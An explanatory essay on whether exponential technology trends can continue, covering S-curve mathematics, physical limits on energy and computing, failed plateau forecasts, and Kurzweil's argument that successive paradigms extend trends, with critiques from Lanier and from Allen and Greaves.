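# Can exponential trends continue indefinitely? The argument from one paradigm succeeding another

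## Exponential growth, S-curves and the question in dispute

An exponential trend is growth by a constant factor per unit of time. A quantity that doubles every two years grows exponentially, as does a bank balance that earns 5% a year. Some measures of technology, such as computer speed per dollar, have grown in roughly this way for decades, and forecasters extend such trends to estimate when machines will reach a given level of performance. Critics object that no exponential lasts. In the best-known reply, *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the American inventor Ray Kurzweil grants that every technology reaches its limits but argues that another one takes over and continues the trend. The two sides often misunderstand each other, partly because they are thinking of different curves.

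### Exponential trends and doubling times

The formula for an exponential trend is

x(t) = x₀·e^(rt)

where x₀ is the value at time zero, r is the growth rate and e is the constant 2.718. At every moment the quantity grows by r times its present size. The absolute gains get larger and larger, while the percentage gain per year stays the same.

Setting e^(rT) equal to 2 gives the doubling time, T = ln 2 / r, or about 0.693 divided by the growth rate. A growth rate of 0.35 per year therefore means a doubling roughly every two years. Ten doublings multiply the starting value by 1,024 and twenty multiply it by about a million, so a small disagreement over how long a trend will last can lead to a very large one over where it will end up.

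Taking the logarithm of both sides turns the formula into ln x = ln x₀ + rt, a straight line with slope r. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal factors (the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100), so an exponential trend plots as a straight line and a forecaster can extend it with a ruler. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, made a much-discussed forecast this way. For each AI model, it estimated the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing, measuring length as the time a human expert would need. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) point out in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of that length against the model's release date, which is the same as fitting an exponential to the length itself.

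### The S-curve and its early likeness to an exponential

Bacteria in a dish multiply exponentially at first, then crowd each other, and stop when the dish is full. Growth of this kind traces an S-curve. The standard form is the logistic curve, which the Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst devised in the 1830s to describe populations:

x(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

K is the ceiling, which the curve approaches but does not pass. The time t₀ is the inflection point, when absolute growth is fastest. Putting t = t₀ into the formula gives x = K/2, so the inflection point of a logistic curve comes at half the ceiling.

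To find the growth rate, differentiate the formula and divide by x. The result is r·e^(−r(t − t₀)) / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))), and since x/K equals 1 / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))), this simplifies to

growth rate = r(1 − x/K).

While x is much smaller than K, the bracket is nearly 1 and x grows almost exponentially at rate r. As x approaches K, the bracket approaches zero.

The same bracket also gives the distance between the two curves. The pure exponential that the logistic curve resembles in its early days is K·e^(r(t − t₀)). Dividing the logistic curve by it leaves 1 / (1 + e^(r(t − t₀))), which again equals 1 − x/K. So the percentage by which an S-curve has fallen below its exponential is simply the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. For a curve that starts out doubling every two years, the numbers are:

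| Level, as a share of the ceiling | Shortfall below the pure exponential | Growth rate | Doubling time at the current rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.99r | 2.02 years |
| 10% | 10% | 0.90r | 2.2 years |
| 50% | 50% | 0.50r | 4 years |
| 90% | 90% | 0.10r | 20 years |

(The last doubling time is only a way of expressing the rate. At 90% of the ceiling no further doubling can happen.)

Data on a technology usually scatter by much more than 10%. When the technology is at a tenth of its ceiling, the data will therefore look like a good straight line on a logarithmic scale, with no sign of a coming bend, even though the inflection point is only about six years away with these numbers.

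*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) examines how hard it is to predict the course of an S-curve, or sigmoid, from early data. Early data carry a lot of information about the growth rate but very little about the ceiling or the inflection point. Better measurement doesn't necessarily help. The paper describes a family of S-curves that grow as pure exponentials up to half the ceiling and only then begin to slow, so even infinitely many perfect measurements from the lower half would leave the ceiling completely unknown.

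In principle, three perfect measurements determine an entire logistic curve, but real measurements contain noise. Sandberg and colleagues took five noisy points from before the inflection point of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, estimated the ceiling from them, and repeated this 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88, or 1.04 when they supplied the true growth rate. These averages are close to the true ceiling, but the method assumed from the start that the ceiling lay between 0 and 2, a range whose midpoint is the right answer. They also warn that the uncertainty in any single trial is far larger than the averages suggest.

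Fitted S-curves also tend to err in the same direction. Sandberg and colleagues found that fits made before the inflection point tend to put the ceiling at about twice the current level and the inflection point close to the present. A forecaster who fits an S-curve to a growing quantity will therefore often conclude that growth is starting to slow about now, and would have concluded much the same several years earlier.

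So a good fit to past data does little to show which curve growth will follow. METR's straight line fits its data very closely (an R² of 0.98, where 1 would be perfect). Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to METR's results for 15 leading models and got an inflection point of 6 June 2025, which had already passed when they wrote. They say that data alone cannot rule out either curve, and they present theirs as a plausible alternative rather than a rigorous forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay on this dispute, puts their fit at the top of a list of slowdowns that forecasters announced too early. Doing better than curve-fitting requires knowing something about the process behind the numbers. In technology, this mostly means knowing which method is producing the growth and how much further it can go.

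### Paradigm, performance measure and envelope

A *paradigm*, in this debate, is one basic method of doing a job, such as computing with vacuum tubes. This is Kurzweil's usage, and it has little to do with Thomas Kuhn's use of the word for the shared framework of a whole science. A *performance measure* is the quantity on the vertical axis of the graph, such as calculations per second per dollar. The *envelope* is the curve of the best performance available at each date by any method.

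An invented example shows how these come apart. Suppose a country sends its messages by relay riders, and someone tracks messages delivered per dollar. The riders start at 1 and double their performance every two years, but horses and roads impose a ceiling of 100. In the same year an inventor builds an electric wire that manages only 0.1 messages per dollar. The wire improves at the same initial pace, and its ceiling is 10,000. If both methods follow logistic curves, the figures come out like this:

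| Year | Riders | Wire | Envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 10 | 24 | 3 | 24 |
| 20 | 91 | 101 | 101 |
| 30 | 99.7 | 2,468 | 2,468 |

In year 20 the riders' S-curve has almost finished, but growth in the envelope picks up again as the wire takes over. In year 10 hardly anybody would have expected the next advance to come from the wire, since it was about eight times worse than the riders.

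But the envelope in this example is not an exponential trend. It grows 24-fold in the first decade, about fourfold in the second and 24-fold in the third. A steady doubling every two years would have reached 1,024 by year 20, ten times what the country had. Growth slowed sharply in the second decade even though a successor with a far higher ceiling did arrive. Keeping the envelope exponential therefore takes a good deal more than replacing one method with another.

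The choice of performance measure matters just as much. Had the observer tracked messages per horse, the telegraph could not have appeared on the graph, and the trend would have ended with the riders. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is similarly narrow because it cannot continue once another technology replaces chips. Kurzweil prefers computing speed per $1,000, adjusted for inflation, which allowed him to put 49 machines from across the twentieth century on one graph, from mechanical calculators to personal computers. This is a reasonable choice, since people buy computers for calculations rather than for transistors. But it means that a report that Moore's law has ended and a report that Kurzweil's trend continues may both be correct.

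### The objection, the reply and three different claims

The objection is that every process of growth draws on something finite, so every exponential trend must eventually slow down and level off. On this view, anyone who extends a straight line on a logarithmic scale ignores the slowdown, which is the only certain thing about the trend's future.

The reply is that individual methods level off, and that when one nears its ceiling, people replace it with another whose ceiling is higher. The overall trend follows the envelope of these successive S-curves, so it can continue after each method has levelled off.

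How far these two conflict depends on what the forecaster has claimed, and there are at least three possibilities:

- The trend lasts for ever.
- The trend outlasts the present method.
- The trend lasts until a given date, or until it reaches a given level.

The objection is strongest against a trend that lasts forever, but few forecasters, if any, defend such a trend. Kurzweil doesn't, and he calls the capacity of matter and energy to support intelligent processes a valid issue. He expects it to matter within a couple of centuries, but not in this one.

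A trend can outlast the present method only if a successor does better on the same performance measure and arrives before the old method has stalled for long. Kurzweil accepts a burden of proof here, writing in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* that a straight line on a logarithmic scale may be extended only after checking that paradigms to support it are available and will not saturate.

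Most forecasts only require a trend to continue until a certain date. METR's report predicted that within five years AI systems would be able to automate many software tasks that take a person a month. That prediction can come true even if the trend collapses in the sixth year. According to Astral Codex Ten, the slogan that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids is technically true but doesn't specify when, and the practical question is whether the curve reaches the level people care about before it bends.

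For a single method, the accuracy of an exponential forecast depends on the height of the ceiling. Suppose a quantity doubles every two years and is forecast to grow 32-fold in ten. If it follows a logistic curve with a ceiling 1,000 times the present level, it reaches the forecast level about a month late. With a ceiling at 64 times the present level, it is two years late, which is still accurate enough for many purposes. With a ceiling at 20 times the present level, it never gets there, and the forecast fails unless another method takes over. The objector therefore needs some reason to think the ceiling is low, beyond the fact that there is one.

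A forecast for a distant enough date can still depend on a successor to the current technology. In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that around 2023, $1,000 would buy 20 million billion calculations per second, his estimate of the capacity of a human brain. In the same essay he expected Moore's law to end no later than 2019. By his dates, the growth in the last four years of the forecast had to come from a method that had not yet taken over.

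## The objection that every exponential must end

The objection assumes that growth uses up something finite, such as land, energy, materials, money or customers. Exponential growth exhausts any finite supply it draws on, and even a very large supply doesn't last long. This is true even if nobody can yet tell which supply will run out and stop the trend.

### Why a finite supply runs out so quickly

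Suppose a stock of fuel would last N years at today's rate of use, x₀. If use grows at rate r, total use up to time T is (x₀/r)(e^(rT) − 1). Setting this equal to the stock, N·x₀, gives the time until the fuel is gone:

T = ln(1 + rN) / r

If use grows 2.3% a year, a stock that would last a thousand years at today's rate of use runs out in 138 years. A stock a thousand times larger runs out in 437 years, only about three times as long.

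The most doubtful part of the objection is the assumption that resource use must keep rising in proportion to growth. Lamp makers have learnt to get far more light from the same energy, and in principle an economy could grow on a fixed supply of energy if each dollar of output needed less and less of it. The physicist Tom Murphy argues against this possibility in *Limits to economic growth* (2022). He assumes that half the economy needs no physical resources and that the other half, which supplies food, energy and materials, has stopped growing. If the whole economy still grows tenfold per century, the second half's share falls from 50% to 5% after a hundred years and 0.5% after two hundred. He considers this absurd, since one person could then afford to buy up everything that everyone needs and raise the price.

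Economists tend to be less worried. Malani's *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* describes a long-standing debate, often between natural scientists and economists, over whether productivity and substitution can relax resource constraints. Murphy's argument here depends on how markets would behave, and it's less secure than his physics. Food's share of household spending has fallen a long way in rich countries without anyone cornering the supply, although the supply was growing at the time. The objection is much stronger where a law of nature sets the minimum amount of a resource that each unit of growth requires.

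### From Malthus to Moore

Thomas Malthus gave the argument its classic form in 1798, in *An Essay on the Principle of Population*. He reasoned that an unchecked population doubles every 25 years, while the food supply grows by at most a fixed amount in the same period. After 225 years, the population would have multiplied by 512 and the food supply by 10. He concluded that growth must stop long before then, through hunger, disease or fewer births.

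Verhulst's logistic equation expressed this check mathematically. Malthus and Verhulst both thought land set the ceiling. Murphy points out that Malthus and the other early economists took land to be the ultimate resource and did not foresee what fossil fuels would make possible. They were right that growth in a finite world is only a phase, but the phase lasted much longer than they expected.

Herbert Stein, an economist who had chaired President Nixon's Council of Economic Advisers, gave the shortest version of this objection in the 1980s: "If something cannot go on forever, it will stop." He was talking about American deficits, and meant that an unsustainable trend will end without a special programme to stop it. The remark is nearly a tautology, which makes it impossible to refute, but it gives no date for when a trend will end.

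Gordon Moore, after whom Moore's law is named, raised this objection himself. In *No Exponential is Forever*, a 2003 talk to chip engineers, he said that no physical quantity can keep changing exponentially forever, and that projecting such a change far enough always leads to some kind of catastrophe. One such exponential was the number of transistors the industry shipped each year, which had grown about 300-million-fold in 35 years. For part of that time it doubled annually, so the industry built more electronics in a year than had existed when the year began.

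Although Moore believed in a limit, he expected at least another decade of progress. "Your job is delaying forever," he told the engineers, and he spent much of the talk on ways to do so, including new insulating materials, transistors with the gate wrapped around three sides, and light of much shorter wavelength for printing circuits.

### Physical limits and the doublings they leave

If a quantity now stands at x₀ and its limit is C, an exponential trend has log₂(C/x₀) doublings left. Because this number is logarithmic, it depends surprisingly little on the size of the limit. Multiplying C by 1,000 adds log₂ 1,000, or just under ten doublings.

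The energy efficiency of computing is limited by a principle from the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer, who argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If, for example, a chip uses a femtojoule (10⁻¹⁵ joules) to erase each bit, it uses about 350,000 times the minimum. That leaves room for about 18.4 doublings of efficiency, which would take about 37 years at one doubling every two years. Cooling the chip would lower the minimum, but the refrigerator would use up the energy saved. A computer that never erased anything would not be subject to this limit, and some researchers are trying to design such machines.

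Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), looked for a limit that would apply to any technology and any civilisation. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, everything beyond a certain distance recedes too fast for light to cross the gap. Even a civilisation with perfect machines could therefore collect only a finite amount of energy, which they put at about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules. The expansion also fills space with faint radiation at a temperature of about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, and keeping a computer colder than that takes energy. Dividing the energy supply by kT ln 2 at this temperature gives 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits as the most information that anyone could process in one place. They concluded that Moore's law cannot continue unabated for more than 600 years.

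Even 600 years looks too long. At 18 months per doubling, that is 400 doublings, about the number needed to go from a single bit to the limit of 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits. If the world already processes, say, 10³⁰ bits a year, about 100 of those doublings have already happened, and the limit is about 450 years away.

Murphy applies similar reasoning to energy. Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can shed heat only by radiating it into space. In 2000, human energy use was about a ten-thousandth of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. Murphy assumes that it grows by 2.3% a year, a little below the long-run American rate, because this gives a convenient factor of ten per century. Human waste heat would then match the absorbed sunlight in about 400 years, and soon afterwards the Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water. This would happen whether the energy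 came from coal, fusion or a source nobody has thought of yet. Murphy expects energy growth to stop much sooner, and notes that it has already been weakening for 50 years.

An earlier version of the calculation, which Murphy published in 2011 on his blog Do the Math, shows how little longer growth can continue each time a limit is raised. Covering all the world's land with solar panels of 20% efficiency would meet growing demand for 275 years. Making the panels perfectly efficient would add 70 years, and covering the oceans as well would add another 55. Capturing the entire output of the Sun would let growth continue for 1,350 years in total. Capturing the output of all 100 billion stars in the galaxy would add only 1,100 more. Murphy later noted that light could not cross the galaxy in that time.

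The table compares these limits. The energy rows use Murphy's assumption of a doubling every 30 years, and the computing rows use the illustrative starting points above.

| Limit | Room for growth | Doublings left | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy: sunlight on all land, 20% efficiency | 600-fold | 9 | 275 years |
| Energy: waste heat boils water at the Earth's surface | about 20,000-fold | 14 | just over 400 years |
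| Energy: the Sun's whole output | 3 × 10¹³ | 45 | 1,350 years |
| Energy: every star in the galaxy | 3 × 10²⁴ | 81 | 2,450 years |
| Computing: Landauer's minimum at room temperature | 350,000-fold | 18 | 37 years |
| Computing: all the energy anyone could collect | about 10⁹⁰ | about 300 | about 450 years |

Murphy's textbook *Energy and Human Ambitions on a Finite Planet* makes the same point on a more familiar scale. If resource use grows by 2% a year and is now one-eighth of what the planet can support, it will reach the limit after three doublings, or about a century. A second planet would add 35 years.

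These numbers show that exponential growth in energy or computing can't last for ever, and Kurzweil also accepts that there are ultimate limits. They are much less useful for working out when growth will stop. A rough ceiling would be enough for a rough date, because an error of a factor of 1,000 in the ceiling moves the end of an exponential by only ten doubling times. But the two computing limits in the table are about 280 doublings apart, partly because one concerns efficiency and the other total output, and any practical ceiling may be far below both. Lloyd (1999), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, calls Moore's law "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature" and warns that nothing guarantees that engineers will ever reach the physical limits. Those limits therefore give only the latest possible date for the end of a trend.

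### Why early data don't reveal the ceiling

A critic who can't get a date from physics might try to get one from the data, by fitting an S-curve and reading off its ceiling. Verhulst did this himself for Belgium. In 1845 he took the country's population in 1815, 1830 and 1845, which he put at 3.627, 4.247 and 4.801 million. For three equally spaced values y₀, y₁ and y₂, the logistic curve that passes through them has the ceiling

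K = y₁(y₀y₁ + y₁y₂ − 2y₀y₂) / (y₁² − y₀y₂)

With Verhulst's figures this gives a ceiling of 6.6 million. Belgium now has almost 12 million people.

The denominator shows why the method is so fragile. On a pure exponential y₁² equals y₀y₂ exactly, so the denominator is zero and there is no ceiling. The formula gets its ceiling entirely from the amount by which the middle value exceeds the one that an exponential would give. In Verhulst's data the excess is 1.8%. A small error in the 1830 count therefore changes everything:

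| Population in 1830 | Fitted ceiling |
|---|---|
| 4.289 million (1% higher) | 5.8 million |
| 4.247 million (Verhulst's figure) | 6.6 million |
| 4.205 million (1% lower) | 9.7 million |
| 4.162 million (2% lower) | none |

Few nineteenth-century censuses were accurate to 1%, and few measures of technology are today.

Even with many data points, an S-curve fitted early in a trend tends to underestimate the ceiling. Wagenvoort (2026) tested this by simulation in an Oxford doctoral thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves*. He generated 50 yearly observations from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 10,000, added moderate noise, fitted an S-curve and compared the fitted ceiling with the true one. He did this 10,000 times for each of many stages of growth. When the data ended at 5% of the true ceiling, the median fitted ceiling was only about 40% of the true one, and half of the fits fell between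 20% and 55%. A forecaster relying on the median fit at that stage would have seen a level of 500 and predicted eightfold growth to about 4,000, when the curve would actually grow twentyfold. The bias persisted until the data covered 30–40% of the curve.

These results come from a fitting method that matched the noise in the simulated data. When Wagenvoort used ordinary non-linear least squares, which didn't match it, the median estimate rose to about 70% of the true ceiling, but the middle half of the estimates ran from a fifth of the true ceiling to 20 times it. The estimates of the growth rate stayed close to the truth throughout, as one would expect from Sandberg and colleagues. Noisier data make the bias worse, according to *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods.

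Wagenvoort also proposes a correction. He simulates many curves with the growth rate and noise estimated from the real data, measures how far the fitted ceilings typically fall below the true one, and scales up the original estimate accordingly. In simulations with moderate noise, this brings the median very close to the true ceiling. Applied to solar power, it gives about 9,000 gigawatts of capacity in 2030, up from 1,852 in 2024, or a doubling roughly every two years and seven months. But the solar data are about five times as noisy as his main simulations, and he warns that the projection is quite uncertain. The correction also assumes that growth follows an S-curve of the chosen shape. So the thesis is good evidence that a ceiling fitted to early data is usually too low, but much weaker evidence about where any particular ceiling is.

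### Plateaus forecast too early

Besides fitting curves badly, forecasters can expect a plateau too soon because they misjudge physical limits. In a 2003 talk, Moore, who knew as much about chips as anyone, listed limits that he had expected and the industry had passed. He once thought that circuit features could not get smaller than about 1 micron, or a couple of wavelengths of visible light, because it is hard to print an image finer than the wavelength of the light used to make it. After the industry moved to ultraviolet light, he thought a quarter of a micron might be the limit. By 2003 factories were producing chips with 90-nanometre technology, 11 times finer than his first limit, and engineers could print lines a quarter as wide as the wavelength of their light. The industry usually halved dimensions every six years, so his first limit was off by more than 20 years of progress.

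He was wrong about insulating layers too. Around the time he co-founded Intel in 1968, he calculated that layers thinner than 100 nanometres would have too many random flaws to work. By 2003 they were down to a couple of nanometres, because oxygen reacts with silicon in a way that keeps the layer intact, which he had not accounted for in his statistics. Engineers at Western Electric made a similar mistake in about 1960, when they estimated that a transistor might eventually cost 60 cents to make. The average price in 2003 was a fifth of a millionth of a dollar, about 21 halvings lower.

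These people argued from physical or economic reasons, not from a curve fitted to data, and their reasons were mostly sound for the methods they had in mind. But they mistook the limit of one method for the limit of the whole enterprise.

Forecasts of oil production have failed repeatedly, even though data are plentiful and oil is finite. The geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that American production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. American production did peak in 1970, but it passed that peak almost half a century later, after drillers had learnt to extract oil from shale. World production kept rising well beyond 2000, while, as Sandberg and colleagues recount, papers kept announcing that its peak was imminent. Forecasts of the COVID-19 pandemic failed sooner. A peer-reviewed paper published in July 2020 predicted that the pandemic would peak that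 October and infect a total of 14.12 million people. By September 2021, when Sandberg and colleagues wrote, the number of cases was already at least ten times as high.

Solar power is probably the best-known case. The International Energy Agency publishes projections every year in its *World Energy Outlook*. Astral Codex Ten describes a chart of successive editions, in which projected annual installations of solar panels always level off almost immediately while actual installations keep growing. If installations did level off, total capacity would still grow, but by the same amount each year, so its percentage growth rate would start to fall at once. The agency's scenarios depend on assumptions about government policy and are not strictly forecasts, but an error that recurs in the same direction for years is hard to attribute to chance.

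United Nations projections of birth rates show the same pattern for a declining trend. In countries where the birth rate has been falling, the UN has repeatedly projected that the decline would soon slow, and the decline has repeatedly continued at its old pace. The UN is surely right that the decline must eventually slow, because a birth rate can't fall below zero. Astral Codex Ten notes that South Korea's birth rate may have stopped falling in 2025, while Colombia's and Chile's are still falling.

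These failures should count less against the next person who predicts a plateau than the list suggests, because Astral Codex Ten and Sandberg and colleagues were both collecting examples of bad forecasts, and neither counted how often predicted plateaus arrive on time. Hubbert's date for America, for example, was good. But the examples do show that knowing a limit exists gives very little help in predicting when it will arrive, even to experts studying a finite resource.

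Sometimes, though, a physical limit does give a useful date for the end of a trend. For a long time, better methods of lighting kept replacing worse ones, from candles through gas lamps, incandescent bulbs and fluorescent tubes to LEDs. According to Murphy, LEDs are now within a factor of three of the theoretical maximum for white light, which leaves fewer than two doublings. If efficiency keeps improving tenfold per century, progress will end before 2100. We can predict that this trend will end soon because the limit is known, close, and the same for every possible successor. Critics of other exponential trends can usually point only to a distant limit on every technology or a nearby limit on the one in use.

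## The reply that a new paradigm takes over

Kurzweil made this reply famous, but forecasters had already built a method on it in the 1960s.

### From envelope curves to the law of accelerating returns

Robert Ayres, an American physicist at the Hudson Institute think tank, was an early advocate of envelope-curve forecasting. Erich Jantsch, an Austrian-born astrophysicist who had turned to studying forecasting, described the method in *Technological Forecasting in Perspective*, his 1967 survey for the OECD. The forecaster first picks a measure of what a technology does for its users, such as the top speed of transport rather than the horsepower of locomotives. The forecaster then plots that measure for every method that has supplied it, draws a smooth curve over the tops of the separate S-curves, and extends this envelope to get the forecast. Particle accelerators were a popular example,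 because their record energy had risen roughly tenfold every six or seven years while physicists replaced one design with another.

Extrapolating the envelope lets a forecaster predict a level of performance without knowing what kind of machine will reach it, which is useful because the next technology is often obscure or not yet invented. But an engineer who extrapolates a single technology can check the forecast against that technology's physics. Once the envelope passes the limits of every known technology, the forecaster can check it only against the regularity of past replacements.

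Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, applied the idea to computing. In *Mind Children* (1988), and again in *Robot* about ten years later, he charted computing power per dollar back through the machines that preceded the integrated circuit. He then extended the trend to estimate when a computer would match the human brain.

Kurzweil presented his law of accelerating returns in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and developed it in a 2001 essay named after it. He wrote *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) to answer critics of the first book, and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) repeats the main argument. He added to the older method a reason for the envelope to keep rising. He holds that technology, like biological evolution, feeds back on itself because people use the best methods from one stage to create the next.

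### The argument in six premises

Kurzweil never set out the argument as a list, but he asserts each of these premises somewhere:

1. Every paradigm follows an S-curve. "Every paradigm does this," Kurzweil said of levelling off, in a talk that *Partisan Review* printed in its *Information Technology Symposium* (2000). He included biological paradigms such as DNA.
2. As a paradigm nears its ceiling, people search harder for a substitute. "The pressure to explore and discover a new paradigm increases," as Kurzweil wrote in *One Half of an Argument* (2001).
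3. Substitutes are already waiting. In the symposium he counted "at least twenty paradigms waiting to take over" from Moore's law.
4. One of them arrives in time and has a higher ceiling. He said there that it isn't always easy to predict which one will prevail, but that "invariably there's one that does have the best fit".
5. The performance measure stays the same across the change. The basic measures of an information technology "transcend each specific S-curve", he wrote in a reply to the physicist Theodore Modis.
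6. The ultimate physical limits are far off. "We won't approach those limits during this century," Kurzweil wrote in 2001.

Hardly anyone disputes that individual methods level off. People plausibly search harder for a substitute when they need one, but they may not find one. Governments have funded fusion power research for some 70 years, and no fusion plant sells electricity yet.

Having twenty possible substitutes is more reassuring if they would fail for separate reasons. Suppose each has a 10% chance of being ready in time. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one is ready in time is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If they all face the same obstacle, the probability could be close to 10%. Rivals to the silicon chip share one large obstacle, since each has to compete with an industry that has spent decades and enormous sums on making silicon cheap. In 2001 Kurzweil listed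 three-dimensional silicon chips, carbon nanotubes, and optical, crystalline, DNA and quantum computing. Of these, only three-dimensional silicon chips have become a mass-market product in ordinary computers, mostly as memory.

The argument depends on the word "invariably", and Kurzweil's evidence for it is that computing has changed paradigm four times, from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. For someone with no other information, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 5/6 that the next change succeeds after four successes in four attempts. The probability that the next three changes all succeed is 5/6 × 6/7 × 7/8, or about 63%. Even this may be too high, since people choose computing as the example because its successors arrived. A forecaster who knows that a good substitute is nearly ready could reasonably give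 a much higher probability, but would then be relying on that substitute rather than on the historical pattern.

Even if all six premises are true, they don't guarantee an exponential trend, because they don't specify how early a successor must arrive or how much higher its ceiling must be.

### Rabbits in Australia

Rabbits that reach a new country multiply exponentially until they run short of food and space. Kurzweil mentions the rabbits of Australia as the standard example that critics use against him, and answers that the resources of an evolutionary process are "relatively unbounded". He names two. One is the order the process has already built up, which provides tools for the next stage, as when engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. The other is what he calls the chaos of the environment, meaning a steady supply of variety, which comes from mutations and changing conditions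 in biology and from human ingenuity and changing markets in technology.

He drew a sharper distinction in his 2005 book, in a passage he quotes in his reply to Modis. He wrote that S-curves are typical where a system of "relatively fixed complexity" copies itself and competes for finite local resources. The millionth rabbit, for example, needs as much grass as the first. But a technology can change its design as it grows, and a new computer may do a thousand times as much as an old one with the same amount of material.

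This answers part of the objection, since knowledge doesn't run out when people use it. But research also uses money, energy and people. Under Kurzweil's own law, people devote more resources to a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, and he uses this growth in spending to explain why computing has sped up. Spending on computing can't outgrow the economy forever, so resources limit this part of the growth, as they did for the rabbits. In his account, computing would still improve exponentially on a fixed budget, but that holds only if better tools keep making up for the increasing difficulty of the remaining problems.

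Kurzweil's concession that physical limits will matter within a couple of centuries is about computation as a whole, which he expects to grow exponentially "at least until we 'saturate' the Universe" with intelligence. His 2012 reply to Modis implies an earlier limit for the price-performance of computing, which he estimated from the physics of computation had "trillions fold improvement yet to go". A trillionfold improvement is about 40 doublings, which would be used up in the early 2050s at one doubling a year, the rate he gave in 2001. Total computation could still grow after that if people built more machines, but each further doubling would then take more energy and materials.

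### Lanier on choosing the points

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for his early work on virtual reality, asked whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck" by choosing points that fit the curve he wanted. As a counterexample, Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, chose points that make space exploration appear to be winding down for good: Sputnik, the Apollo landings, the space shuttle, and the failed Mars missions of the 1990s. He didn't consider this a meaningful extrapolation, but thought it essentially similar to Kurzweil's.

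Kurzweil replied that adding more machines to his graphs only made the trends clearer, and asked whether Lanier really imagined that some calculating device from about 1901 had better price-performance than one from 2001. This is a good defence of the claim that computing has become vastly cheaper, which Lanier had not denied, but it doesn't show that the improvement was exponential. It also doesn't defend Kurzweil's other kind of graph, which plots milestones from the Cambrian explosion, when most major groups of animals appeared, to modern technology. Somebody has to decide which events count as milestones. Lanier illustrated this by listing moral milestones, from 1776 through the American Civil War and women's suffrage to civil rights and gay rights, and remarking that by this method moral progress should have become infinitely fast in about 1969.

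Lanier's other example was the size of dinosaurs. An evolutionary arms race made many animals bigger and bigger, and he imagined a "Kurzweilosaurus" predicting descendants as large as the universe. But that arms race ended and others replaced it, so evolution continued without producing ever larger animals. This is a problem for the premise that the performance measure stays the same. Kurzweil answered that greater size may or may not help an animal, but better price-performance clearly helps a technology.

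Kurzweil's own remarks about transport weaken that answer. Lanier had argued that cars and freeways failed to improve as forecasters once hoped because of "lock-in", meaning that they were too entrenched to replace. Kurzweil agreed that transport was "resting at the top of an S-curve", but said that telecommunications had met many of the needs that people used to meet by travelling, which left little pressure for a new paradigm. He may be right about the cause, but faster and cheaper travel would still be an advantage. An advantage is evidently not enough to keep a trend going. A forecaster who extended the envelope of travel speed in 1960 would have been wrong, even though a new technology did take over many of the purposes that travel had served.

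A trend can also continue without producing what people expected from it. Lanier recalled a 1966 prediction in *Time* magazine that by 2000 automation would free Americans from having to work. Americans kept working, although productivity continued to grow exponentially.

### Allen and Greaves on the complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (*Technology Review*, 2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves argued that the law of accelerating returns is an assertion about how past progress predicts future progress, not a physical law, and that such laws "will work until they don't". According to extracts in the blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), Kurzweil replied that Allen had confused a paradigm with the longer trend. Shrinking vacuum tubes improved computing until it no longer could, and then another paradigm continued the improvement.

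Kurzweil also defended the idea of a law that isn't strictly a law of physics. Nobody can predict the path of one gas molecule, but the laws of thermodynamics predict the behaviour of the gas very well. In the same way, he argued, individual technology projects are unpredictable but their overall result follows a smooth path. The analogy is reasonable for the thousands of small improvements that engineers make within a paradigm, but much weaker for the replacement of one paradigm by another. The average behaviour of a gas is so reliable because even a cubic centimetre of air contains more than 10¹⁹ molecules, whereas computing had been through only four changes of paradigm.

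Allen and Greaves's main objection concerned software. As AI Impacts, a research group, reconstructs it in *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, human-level AI needs suitable software as well as fast hardware, and people could get that software in three ways: by understanding the brain in scientific detail, by duplicating brains, or by creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought a detailed understanding by 2045 unlikely because of what they called the complexity brake. As scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more and more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, according to passages reproduced in *Existential risk from AI*. Breakthroughs come at irregular intervals, so faster computers don't bring a steady acceleration in understanding.

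Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that his critics had cited only his 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in his 2005 book. He replied that the brain's design can't contain more information than the genome does. He had earlier estimated the genome's information at about 23 million bytes once repeated sequences are removed, which is less than a copy of Microsoft Word. The brain's 100 trillion connections must therefore come largely from learning and the repetition of simpler patterns. This is a reason to think the design is finite and fairly compact, but it doesn't show that the design is easy to find, since a short program can be very hard to work out from its output.

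Language models have since acquired a wide range of abilities through training on huge amounts of text, without the deep understanding of human cognition that Allen and Greaves thought necessary. They also weren't produced by reverse-engineering the brain, which Kurzweil had called the most compelling scenario. A new approach did appear, as he expected, but neither side had correctly identified the obstacle or how it would be overcome.

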